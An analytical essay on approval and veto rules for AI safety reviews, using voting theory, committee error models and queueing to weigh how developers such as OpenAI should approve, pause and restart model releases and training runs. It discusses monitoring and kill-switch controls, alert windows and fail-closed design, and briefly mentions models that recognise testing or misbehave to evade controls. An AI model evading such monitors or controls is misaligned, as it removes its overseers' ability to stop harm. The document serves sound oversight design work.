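The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as more parties can veto it and as their preferences move further apart. Suppose a developer plans ten more weeks of testing, and changing the plan requires agreement from a product lead who wants two weeks and a safety lead who wants six. If each prefers whichever plan is closer to their own ideal, they could agree to replace it with any plan between two and ten weeks.

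A third veto player who would like four weeks makes no difference, because she also prefers all of those plans to the existing one. If she would like nine weeks instead, she will accept only plans between eight and ten, and if she would like ten, the plan cannot change at all. So a company can add several vetoes without restricting itself much if it gives them to people whose views lie between those of its current veto players, but a single veto for someone with quite different views may restrict it a great deal.

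Even one veto can slow a small group's decisions. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which one member of a group of three could block any agreement between the other two. The member with the veto received more of the money, and the groups took longer to agree.

Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which favors whatever happens when the group does nothing. The rule is therefore cautious only when doing nothing is safe. If all nine members of a review body must agree to release a model, one worried member can keep it from the public. The same rule for withdrawing a model that customers already use would let one member keep a dangerous product on the market.

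The economist Joel Guttman objected that unanimity also lets a few members block a project that would harm them slightly but help most of the group a great deal. Miller and Vanberg reply that those who gain from such a project could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, so some version of it could win unanimous support.

That reply is less convincing for a safety review. A product team that offered reviewers money or computing power for their votes would defeat the purpose of having reviewers. The team can offer stronger safeguards instead, which may satisfy a reviewer who worries about misuse but would not satisfy one who thinks nobody understands the model well enough to release it. Patients who would benefit from an earlier release take no part in the review, so they cannot offer anything.

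### When the curves have other shapes

Buchanan and Tullock reasoned in general terms about how the two costs behave. Dougherty and colleagues tested that reasoning by simulating votes by 100 people. In one case, 35 people would typically lose from a proposal, 35 would typically gain, and 30 would on average neither gain nor lose. Each person could also misjudge how the proposal would affect them.

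When the simulated voters considered a single proposal, external cost barely changed among rules that required fewer than 45 of the 100 votes, then fell sharply, and was close to zero above about 55. A 65-vote rule protected people about as well as unanimity because the proposal almost never passed under either. On this evidence, a group may be able to protect itself from a single harmful proposal almost as well with a rule well short of unanimity.

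The researchers then let the proposal's sponsors improve it after each defeat and try again, at a small cost to everyone per round. If each revision improved the proposal by the same amount, every rule produced agreement within about eight rounds, and the best rule was 95 of 100. If each revision improved it less than the last, the strictest rules needed up to 60 rounds, and the best rule fell to 82 of 100. When each round cost ten times as much, the best rules were lower still.

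The number of approvals a developer should require may therefore depend on how quickly it can fix a model that reviewers reject. If a few weeks of work usually resolve their objections, a strict rule causes little delay. If they object to something that nobody knows how to fix, such as a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, the same rule could delay a release for years.

In another simulation, external cost increased as the rule became stricter. Each revision made the proposal better for half the voters and worse for the other half. Voting continued under rules requiring between 40 and 50 votes until a later version passed, and by then the losers stood to lose more. Something similar could happen at a developer if a product team won over hesitant colleagues in other departments by making a model more capable, and the added capability increased the danger to people outside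 the company.

Strict rules also did badly when one group consistently underestimated its gains. Rules requiring more than 85 votes often blocked proposals that would have benefited everybody, because a few mistaken voters could stop them.

These simulations probably make near-unanimity look better than it is, because they leave out some disadvantages of strict rules. The voters do not bargain or hold out, and external cost includes the losses from bad proposals that pass but not the gains people miss when good ones fail.

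Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, questions whether the best rule has to lie between the two extremes. External cost might stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, then fall suddenly. Decision cost might rise more slowly as the required majority grows, because people agree more readily once many of their colleagues have. If both are true, a rule in the middle can be the worst choice.

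Suppose instead that the nine-member body's external cost is 162 − 2k² and its decision cost is 18k − k². These curves have the same values as the original ones at k = 0 and k = 9, but they bend the other way. The total cost is now 177 when one approval is required, 162 when six are required, and 81 under unanimity. Six of nine was the best rule under the original curves, but its total cost is now twice that of unanimity.

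Nguyen also considers a case in which every additional approval costs exactly as much to obtain as it saves. All the rules then have the same total cost, and the group has to choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness. A company that knows only that one cost falls and the other rises as it requires more approvals cannot calculate how many to require.

### Do groups decide more slowly?

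While Alan Blinder was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, he came to think that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000) with students, mostly from Princeton. In the first experiment, 100 students drew coloured balls from a computer-simulated urn. Half the balls were blue and half were red until, at some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour. The students had to guess which colour had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost a point for each draw between the change and their guess.

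The students played alone and in groups of five, which decided sometimes by majority and sometimes by unanimity. Individuals guessed 6.4 draws after the change on average and groups 6.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Groups were right more often than individuals, 89% of the time against 84%. Unanimous groups were slightly faster than majority groups, at 6.3 draws against 6.9. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along at once.

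In the second experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy and had to respond to a change they could not observe directly. Groups responded after an average of 2.3 simulated quarters and individuals after 2.45, but the difference was again not significant. The journal version, also titled *Are two heads better than one?*, reports that groups did not simply follow their average, median or best player.

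Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much information people wanted before they decided. They did not time the discussions, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Their result suggests that a developer's review panel may not ask for more tests than a single reviewer would, though it could still take longer to decide.

The students in each group also received the same score, so they had no reason to bargain. This probably explains much of the contrast with Miller and Vanberg's students, who competed for shares of a fixed sum. Members of a real review body are somewhere in between, because they all want to avoid a disaster but some gain more than others from an early release. A developer might therefore speed up its reviews, without changing the number of approvals it requires, by making sure that no reviewer's pay depends on the launch date.

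Another experiment measured discussion time directly. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups that needed unanimity still talked longer than groups that needed only a majority.

Juries make decisions with much higher stakes, and jurors have no money to divide. Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, a summary of research, reports that larger juries deliberate longer and deadlock more often, but make fewer mistakes. Still, only about 6% of criminal juries fail to agree, according to Waters and Hans's *A Jury of One*, which drew on data from nearly 3,500 jurors.

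If twelve jurors had to agree and made up their minds independently, each would need a 99.5% chance of agreeing for deadlock to be as rare as it is. Jurors evidently influence one another considerably. Some dissenters are persuaded by the evidence and others may give in, but the verdict doesn't show which. The record of a safety panel that always reaches unanimity quickly could likewise leave it unclear whether the doubters changed their minds or got tired of arguing.

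A slow decision can also be a better one. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, groups divided a budget of 24 that might grow if they failed to agree at first. In one version, it had an even chance of reaching 96 in each later round, so waiting was well worth the risk. In that version, groups using majority rule were more likely to settle too early than groups that needed unanimity. Similarly, an extra month of review may reveal a flaw that would have been expensive to discover after release. Buchanan and Tullock's model counts that month only as a cost, so a developer using the model would have to subtract the value of what it expected to learn.

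## How many approvals to require, and who may stop a release

Buchanan and Tullock's model explains why people with conflicting interests might require more approvals. Extra approvals can also help people who all want the same outcome, because any of them may misjudge an AI model. Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that how an organisation arranges its decisions affects both the mistakes its members make and how those mistakes combine.

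Sah and Stiglitz compared hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project before it goes ahead, with what they called polyarchies, in which approval from any one unit is enough. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all n members evaluate the project and any k of them can approve it.

### What extra reviewers buy

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and reviewers err independently. If two reviewers must both approve, an unsafe model passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe model passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the reviewers stop 19% of safe models.

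| Approvals needed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring two of three approvals is the only rule here that makes both errors rarer than they are with a single reviewer, but it takes more of the company's reviewers' time. Each of the other rules makes one error rarer and the other more common. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organisation could easily avoid mistakes altogether if evaluations cost nothing, but Sah (1991) points out that complete reliability would take an infinite number of fallible reviewers.

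The order in which people review a model affects how long the review takes. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. If 5% of models are unsafe, a hierarchy averages 1.87 reviews per model, compared with 2 in a committee. The saving is small because most models are safe and reach the second reviewer. If each review takes a week, a committee finishes in one week, while a hierarchy needs two for more than four-fifths of the models. Sah and Stiglitz expected delay to harm hierarchies most, including through the chance that a competitor acts first.

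### The price of a second approval

With 5% of models unsafe, requiring a second approval prevents 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.008 wrongful releases per model. It also adds 0.95 × (0.19 − 0.10) = 0.0855 wrongful holds. The second approval is therefore worth requiring when a wrongful release is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful hold (0.0855 / 0.008), not counting the reviewers' time.

OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. If a wrongful release did $200 billion of damage, the second approval would be worthwhile unless a wrongful hold cost more than about $19 billion. But a company that expected to pay only a tenth of the damage would prefer a single reviewer if a wrongful hold cost it more than about $2 billion. Sah and Stiglitz measure success by the organisation's own profit, so a developer that used their model without adding the harm to outsiders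 would require too few approvals.

The break-even point also depends on how many models are unsafe. If 1% are, a wrongful release has to be 56 times as bad as a wrongful hold to justify the second approval. If 20% are, it has to be a little over twice as bad. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that a committee should require more approvals when it faces a worse set of projects. A developer could apply this by requiring a second approval only when a model has crossed a capability threshold.

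Nobody can estimate precisely how bad a wrongful release or a wrongful hold would be, so a rule that works across a wide range of estimates is useful. With three reviewers and 5% of models unsafe, requiring two approvals is best whenever a wrongful release is between 1.3 and 48 times as bad as a wrongful hold. Above 48 times, all three reviewers should have to approve.

A company can also accidentally weaken a review by adding reviewers. A panel that needs three approvals from five members passes about 6% of unsafe models. With seven members and the same three approvals, it passes 15%, because the product team has more people to ask. Requiring four approvals lowers this to about 3%. When reviewers are equally prone to both errors, Sah and Stiglitz recommend roughly one more approval for every two new members.

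Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in the working-paper version of their 1986 article, were more favourable to polyarchies, in which any one unit can approve. They judged the conditions in which polyarchies do better to be the more plausible ones. But they were writing about economic organisations in general, and the losses from a bad investment fall mostly on the investor, whereas an unsafe model can injure strangers.

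The AI industry as a whole already resembles a polyarchy, since the public is exposed to a dangerous ability as soon as one developer releases it. If five developers each have an equally unsafe model and each requires two independent approvals, the chance that at least one releases its model is 18%, nearly as high as with one developer and one reviewer.

### When managers settle a split

Requiring two approvals helps only if a single refusal can stop the release. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, studied universities where two faculty committees make recommendations and an administrator decides. If administrators are likely enough to promote a candidate when the committees disagree, two committees lead to more bad promotions than one.

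The same can happen at a developer where management may overrule its advisers. In the example above, two reviewers disagree about 32% of unsafe models. If management releases every model on which they disagree, 36% of unsafe models pass, the same as if either reviewer could approve a release alone. If it releases half of the disputed models, unsafe models pass as often as they would with one reviewer. If it releases more than half, they pass more often, so a company can make its process more permissive by adding a reviewer, even while calling it stricter.

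### When reviewers make the same mistake

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem gives the most optimistic case for adding reviewers. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgements are independent, then the majority's reliability increases towards certainty as the group grows. In the example, a majority vote among five reviewers passes about 6% of unsafe models, and one among eleven passes about 1%.

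Real groups rarely meet the second condition, voter independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call "notoriously violated". Secret voting doesn't solve the problem, because people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared methods and a hot or noisy room as possible causes.

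Suppose the test report for one unsafe model in ten is so misleading that every reviewer approves the model. Each reviewer still approves 20% of unsafe models overall, and reviewers' mistakes about safe models remain independent.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe models that pass, independent reviewers | Unsafe models that pass, same report | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 10% |
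| Two of two | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |

Adding reviewers cannot reduce the pass rate for unsafe models below 10%, but each new reviewer still stops more safe models. A second approval is now worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than 19 times as harmful as a wrongful hold. For a third approval, the ratio is about 156, compared with 48 if the reviewers were independent.

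Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for such misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones under its assumptions, but even a very large group can still be wrong. A developer that has ten people read a report from one flawed test might make better use of their time by running another test.

Reviewers can also fail by deferring to one another. If the head of safety speaks first and a colleague copies her answer half the time, requiring both approvals lets through 12% of unsafe models instead of 4% and stops 14.5% of safe models instead of 19%. The break-even ratio is still 11, but the second reviewer adds only half as much protection.

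Sharing an employer can have a similar effect without anyone copying. If every reviewer knows that a late launch will reduce the company's revenue, they may all interpret an ambiguous result the same way. This weakens a proposal that OpenAI published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI recommended that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that each be able to veto it. The reviewers would include a research department head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Their different responsibilities help, but they would read the same safety case and work for the same chief executive.

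### What makes a second reviewer informative

A second reviewer adds more by using different evidence than by being slightly more accurate. Suppose the first reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models, and the second runs her own test and passes 30%. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals lets through 6% of unsafe models. If the second reviewer also passed only 20% but relied on the same misleading report as the first, requiring both approvals would let through 11%.

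A group should give up only so much accuracy for diversity among its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding much weaker members can make a majority vote less reliable, because they may outvote the people who know the answer. It distinguishes differences in ability from differences in sources of information, and members can be equally able while drawing on different sources. For example, a developer could choose a biologist and a security engineer who are equally good at their jobs and would notice different problems.

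American aviation rules require both the captain and a dispatcher on the ground to sign the release for a scheduled airline flight, and each may sign only if they believe the flight can be made safely. The captain can inspect the aircraft, while the dispatcher follows the weather and other conditions along the route.

Discussion gives each reviewer access to more of the group's evidence, but it also makes them more likely to agree even when they are wrong. A panel can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgement if its members write down their judgements before they meet and then explain any disagreements. This takes little time, and the written judgements also show whether people changed their minds after hearing a new fact or after hearing their boss's opinion.

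Reviewers may also change their standards when they know that someone else will check the model. Sah and Stiglitz found conditions under which reviewers would keep the same standards, even if each tried to allow for the others' mistakes. In their analysis, however, reviewers all want the same outcome and do not choose how hard to work. A busy reviewer at a developer may read a safety case less carefully if two colleagues will read it after her.

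### One person can stop, several must agree to restart

Pausing a training run for a few hours usually does much less harm than letting a dangerous one continue, so it makes sense for a company to require less evidence to pause a run than to cancel it. One way to do this is to let any one reviewer pause it. With three reviewers like those above, this rule would miss only 0.8% of dangerous runs but interrupt 27% of safe ones.

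The outcome of an interrupted run depends on who can restart it. The table assumes the reviewers investigate during the pause and judge the new evidence independently of the old.

| Who must agree to restart | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs that stay stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 49% | Less than 0.1% |
| Two of three | 11% | 0.8% |
| All three | 1.6% | 7% |

If one person can restart the run, the company loses most of the protection that an easy stop provides. When restarting requires unanimous approval, the company abandons 7% of safe runs, compared with 27% if the first refusal is final. If the pause produces no new evidence, the reviewers will probably repeat their first answers, so the second decision adds little.

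OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off model output to research jobs, provides a stop of this kind. Either a person or a monitoring system can order it to stop a job (ETV Bharat, *Explained*, 2026). Starting a job takes more agreement, since *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If each of several managers could veto that safety case, as OpenAI recommended in September, all of them would have to agree before a job could start, while a single person or monitoring system could still stop it.

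After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped a broad class of research at once but restarted it gradually. It restored a more limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. By 18 August, many workloads involving Astra were still waiting. Restarting in pieces takes more decisions, but a mistake about one workload does not put all the others at risk.

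A restart also needs a standard, because otherwise the people who want to resume can argue that any improvement is enough. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that developers' frameworks give numbers for the capabilities that should force them to act, but rarely specify the conditions for resuming. Phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level" leave this to the people making the decision. The post relied on an AI-assisted literature review, so it may have missed some standards. Still, OpenAI's August restart fits the pattern, since the company set its new requirements while the work was paused.

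### Silence and deadlines

Reviewers sometimes fail to answer. Suppose a single reviewer leaves one model in five unreviewed for lack of time, and judges the rest as before. If silence counts as approval, 36% of unsafe models pass and 8% of safe ones are stopped. If silence counts as refusal, 16% of unsafe models pass and 28% of safe ones are stopped. Changing the default affects the results more than many improvements to the reviewer's judgement would.

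Regulators treat silence as consent when they want to avoid delaying ordinary work. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Similarly, OpenAI can release a model unless its SSC acts, although the committee has no fixed deadline for doing so.

For dangerous behaviour during research, OpenAI chose the opposite default. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A disagreement among the teams therefore leads to a pause.

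This still depends on someone being awake and willing to act. According to IT之家, OpenAI went further in September and recommended that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to check it. That is fast for a company, but a model that can break into computer systems without help might do considerable harm in that hour. Stopping the job first and investigating afterwards would be safer, but would interrupt more harmless work.

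OpenAI's *Control Room* also stops model output if the control system fails, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker or a misbehaving model therefore cannot keep a job running by disabling the control system, but an ordinary technical fault could halt research across the company. OpenAI has installed the system in its research infrastructure, where an interruption affects its own staff, and uses separate controls for models that serve customers.

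Deadlines also give people a way to manipulate a review. If silence counts as approval, a product team gains by submitting a very long report just before a holiday. If silence counts as refusal, a reviewer can block a model without giving a reason. A company can discourage both by starting the review period only when the evidence is complete and requiring reviewers to explain any refusal.

### Written dissent and appeal

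A panel that reports only its conclusion leaves out useful information. In the two-reviewer example, where 5% of models are unsafe, a model has a 0.3% chance of being unsafe if both reviewers approve it and an 8.6% chance if they disagree. A chief executive who hears only that "the panel recommends release" cannot tell which of these cases applies.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can make a recommendation that most members oppose. If every dissenting member could attach a short written objection, management and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would know that the group had disagreed, and about what. The objection would not delay the release by itself, so it would be much less of a burden than another veto.

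The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows its employees to submit a written "differing professional opinion" about a decision, and a panel reviews the opinion. An employee who disagrees with the result can appeal to more senior officials. The process gets a lone engineer's argument examined without letting her block the agency's work indefinitely.

The effect of an appeal depends on which decisions people can appeal. If a product team can appeal a refusal to a second body that can approve the model, the model needs approval from only one of the two, and with reviewers like those in the example, 36% of unsafe models would pass. If a dissenter instead always appeals an approval to a second body that can refuse the model, the model needs both approvals, and only 4% of unsafe models would pass. A company that lets only its product team appeal therefore makes its review more permissive, even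 if the people hearing the appeals are impartial.

### Overuse and fear

If many people can stop a release, some of them may do so too often. The LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposed requiring four groups to approve a potentially risky deployment and letting any one of them halt work in an emergency. If four reviewers each independently approved 90% of safe models, requiring all four approvals would stop 34% of them.

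The post partly answers this by suggesting that a group could disagree without using its veto. Suppose each group vetoes a model only when it has strong evidence, and so approves 98% of safe models and 47% of unsafe ones. Four such groups together would stop 8% of safe models and pass 5% of unsafe ones. Two stricter reviewers would pass only slightly fewer unsafe models, 4%, but would wrongly stop more than twice as many safe ones. The four-group arrangement needs more reviewers, however, and their mistakes have to be independent.

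A developer can let many more people make an emergency stop than veto a release, because the stop is short. If 50 people can stop a training run and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake, they will interrupt 39% of safe runs. If checking a false alarm takes four hours, the average run loses about an hour and a half, which matters little for a run that lasts weeks. The average run would lose much more time if a stop lasted until a committee next met.

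People may also be too afraid to use the power. Suppose that five employees can each stop a dangerous run, and each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger but only a 10% chance of speaking up once they do. The chance that anyone stops the run is 34%. One employee who always spoke up would stop it 80% of the time. Giving more people the power to stop a run is therefore a poor substitute for protecting those who use it. Fear also spreads, so a dispute such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could silence many employees at once.

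The post compares its proposal to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against launching but could not veto it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. It argues that a veto would have prevented the disaster. That may be true, but the engineers would have had to use it against the same pressure. The post acknowledges that such a system is "easy to ignore" for anyone who doesn't mean it.

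In some industries, the law protects people who stop work. Workers for the US Department of Energy's contractors, including those at its nuclear sites, have a right to stop work without reprisal when they discover a serious hazard. The department's rules also require them to use this right justifiably and responsibly, which addresses overuse without making workers prove that a hazard is real before they stop.

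Automatic stops triggered by a monitoring system help in a different way, because no employee has to risk their career to call them. OpenAI's September recommendations would also hold the managers responsible for a training run accountable for its safety case and for their response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. This would give managers more reason to listen to people who report incidents, although it may also tempt them to classify fewer events as incidents.

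Little public evidence shows how often people at AI developers use these powers. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, who chairs the SSC, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

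OpenAI could publish both figures without revealing how its models work or who objected to them. Many false alarms would suggest that the monitors were too sensitive. A count of zero could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that nobody dared to object. To find out which, a company could put a deliberate flaw in a practice safety case and see whether any reviewer refused to approve it.

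## What happens when the number of decisions grows

Requiring more approvals can make a review more reliable, but it also reduces the number of cases the reviewers can handle. Total review work is the number of decisions times the number of reviewers per decision times the hours each reviewer spends per decision.

Suppose a company builds six models a year and reviews each one only before release. If five reviewers each spend 20 hours on every review, the reviews take 600 hours a year. The company then decides to also review each model before internal use and at three checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training, and to review ten large training runs. It now makes 40 decisions a year instead of six, and they take 4,000 hours, about what two full-time employees work in a year.

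### Why waiting grows faster than work

The company could hire two more people to do that work, but its reviews might still be slow. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from submission to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both in cases per week. The table applies this formula to a body that can decide ten cases a week.

| Cases arriving per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
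|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

Going from 8 cases a week to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the wait. The wait grows faster than the work because reviewers cannot save free hours from a quiet week for a busy one. If ten or more cases arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit.

The formula assumes that one panel reviews cases one at a time in order of arrival, that cases arrive at random around a steady average, and that none are withdrawn. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, the mean time to a decision at nine arrivals a week would fall from 1 week to 0.55. But product teams often want to launch at the same time of year, and cases that arrive in bunches wait longer than the formula predicts.

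Adding a reviewer to each case can greatly delay decisions when a panel is already busy. Suppose a panel has 100 hours of reviewers' time a week, and each case takes two reviewers five hours each, so it can decide ten cases a week. With a third reviewer on every case, it can decide fewer than seven. If six cases arrive each week, the third reviewer raises the mean time to a decision from a quarter of a week to a week and a half. If eight arrive, the backlog with three reviewers per case keeps growing.

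### The load at AI developers

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed six systems for which the company had published its safety findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released the last four in January and February 2025.

The pace was no slower in late 2026. The eight newest entries in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its collection of documents on how it tests and safeguards its models, included a cybersecurity model, an image generator and several updates to GPT-6 models. Judging by their titles and the dates in OpenAI's *Safety*, at least four of the eight appeared in the 30 days from 7 October to 5 November. The estimate of one major release every 110 days leaves out most such updates. Some of them probably needed little new review, so the number of documents is a poor measure of how many full reviews took place.

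It also leaves out the reviews that OpenAI now requires before internal use and before research jobs that use a model as an agent. Incidents create more work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let any employee flag a suspected incident for its safety and alignment teams to review. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company aims to disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though more complex ones can take longer. These deadlines keep cases from waiting indefinitely, but they also mean a burst of reports can pull staff away from reviewing models.

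Reviewers' time was only one cause of OpenAI's backlog of paused research workloads in August 2026. Many workloads could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Adding people to the panel would not have sped up that work.

A company can also hide a backlog by keeping its launch dates and spending less time on each review. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved in testing o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to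 release, said the tests were less thorough and lacked sufficient resources.

The testers themselves thought this shorter test was worse, though shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since automation can do in hours what took people weeks. Rushing can also cancel out much of the benefit of adding reviewers. If one careful reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models and a hurried one passes 40%, two hurried reviewers who must both approve will pass 16%, even if their mistakes are independent.

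By November 2026, OpenAI had accepted slower releases in exchange for stronger evidence.

### Sorting cases by risk

A busy panel can save time by examining only the cases that look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 50 of them unsafe, and a reviewer approves 20% of the unsafe cases she sees. An initial sort sends 90% of the safe cases and 10% of the unsafe ones down a fast route, where they are all approved.

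| Method | Reviews needed | Unsafe cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every case | 1,000 | 10 |
| Sort, then one reviewer for each risky case | 140 | 14 |
| Sort, then two reviewers who must both approve | 280 | 7 |
| Sort that misses 30% of unsafe cases, then two reviewers | 260 | 16 |

Accurate sorting can therefore save most of the work and still let fewer unsafe cases through, provided the company spends some of the time it saves on the risky cases. With two reviewers on each risky case, sorting does better than giving every case one review as long as it misses fewer than about one unsafe case in six. If it misses 30%, at least 15 unsafe cases will pass, however carefully people review the others.

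The quality of the sorting depends on who does it and what they ask. A product team that fills in its own risk form knows which answers lead to the fast route. It might also split a large change into several small ones that each look harmless. Even an honest team can misclassify a model if nobody thought to ask about its dangerous ability.

### Rules written in advance

A company can also decide some questions before the cases arrive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared two ways of writing laws. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance, but each case then takes less work to decide. Rules therefore take less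 work overall when many similar cases will come up.

Suppose a rule takes 600 hours to write and 5 hours to apply to a case, while judging a case without it takes 35 hours. The rule saves 30 hours per case, so it makes up the time spent writing it after 20 cases. A developer that uses the rule for four major models a year will need five years to reach that point, while one that uses it for 40 decisions a year will need six months.

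A rule may go out of date before it saves as much time as it took to write. OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it 16 months later. At four major models a year, a rule in that version would have applied to about five models. Saving reviewers' time is therefore a weak reason for a developer to write detailed rules about its rarest and most important decisions.

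There are better reasons to write rules early. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. An engineer who knows that a certain test score will trigger stronger security can start building it months before the model is ready. An early rule also makes it harder for managers to relax the requirements when a product is waiting to be released.

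Rules can cover cases they should not and miss cases they should cover. A company that reviewed only models trained with a lot of computing power would spend time on harmless large models and miss a small one that was unusually good at hacking. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether lawmakers decide its content early or late. The company could write a more detailed rule that also covers small models with certain skills, but that rule would take more work to write and apply.

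Much of a safety framework is closer to a standard than a rule. For example, OpenAI's test for deploying a High model is whether the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and people decide what that means only when they review the model.

Tests can go out of date faster than the rules that refer to them. One of OpenAI's standard safety tests checks whether models refuse forbidden requests. The *GPT-5* system card described this test as relatively saturated, because recent models did almost perfectly on it and it no longer helped measure small improvements. A rule requiring a high score on that test would still take time to apply but would rarely block a model.

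Developers can then rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its policy in 2026. But when a threshold changes while a model is waiting for release, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed it because it had learned something or because it no longer wanted to wait.

Meta combines early and late decisions in its product reviews. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, senior experts decide critical questions about products, including some AI products, that existing requirements may not cover. Meta then turns their decisions into requirements for later products. This takes less work than trying to foresee every question, and it bases the rules on real cases. It works best when new cases resemble earlier ones, which is more likely for a photo-sharing feature than for a model with abilities no earlier model had.

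### Passing decisions down

A senior panel can leave routine decisions to people closer to the work. OpenAI already does this to some extent, since its Safety Advisory Group does not have to review every model's move to the next stage. Delegation spreads the work over more people, who also know the system better than the panel does.

A team's standards for approving proposals can drift. Suppose a team accepts any proposal that is only slightly riskier than the last one it approved. If each approval allows 2% more risk than the one before, the accepted risk will double after 35 approvals, even if no single decision looks reckless. Two teams can also drift in different directions, and engineers then learn which one is more likely to approve a proposal.

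The senior panel can look for drift by rechecking a random sample of decisions. If 4% of a team's approvals are wrong and the panel always recognises a bad one, a sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one. But if the team makes only 20 decisions a year, the panel has a 56% chance of finding a mistake even if it rechecks all of them, because there may be none that year. Sampling therefore suits small, frequent decisions. If a team approves frontier models, waiting a year or two to find out whether it is too lenient would be dangerous.

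### Automated review at Meta

Meta has publicly gone furthest in automating review. It examines an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. Current and former employees say privacy reviews became compulsory there after a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. People had previously done almost all of them, and an update could not reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements the team had to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such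 as those posing new kinds of risk, but the product team would usually decide whether to request that review.

The plan combined automation with sorting and delegation. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta also judges them on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* also relayed a report that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

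Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, saw a case for the change. She told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI if it wants to move quickly and keep quality high, but that people should check the systems.

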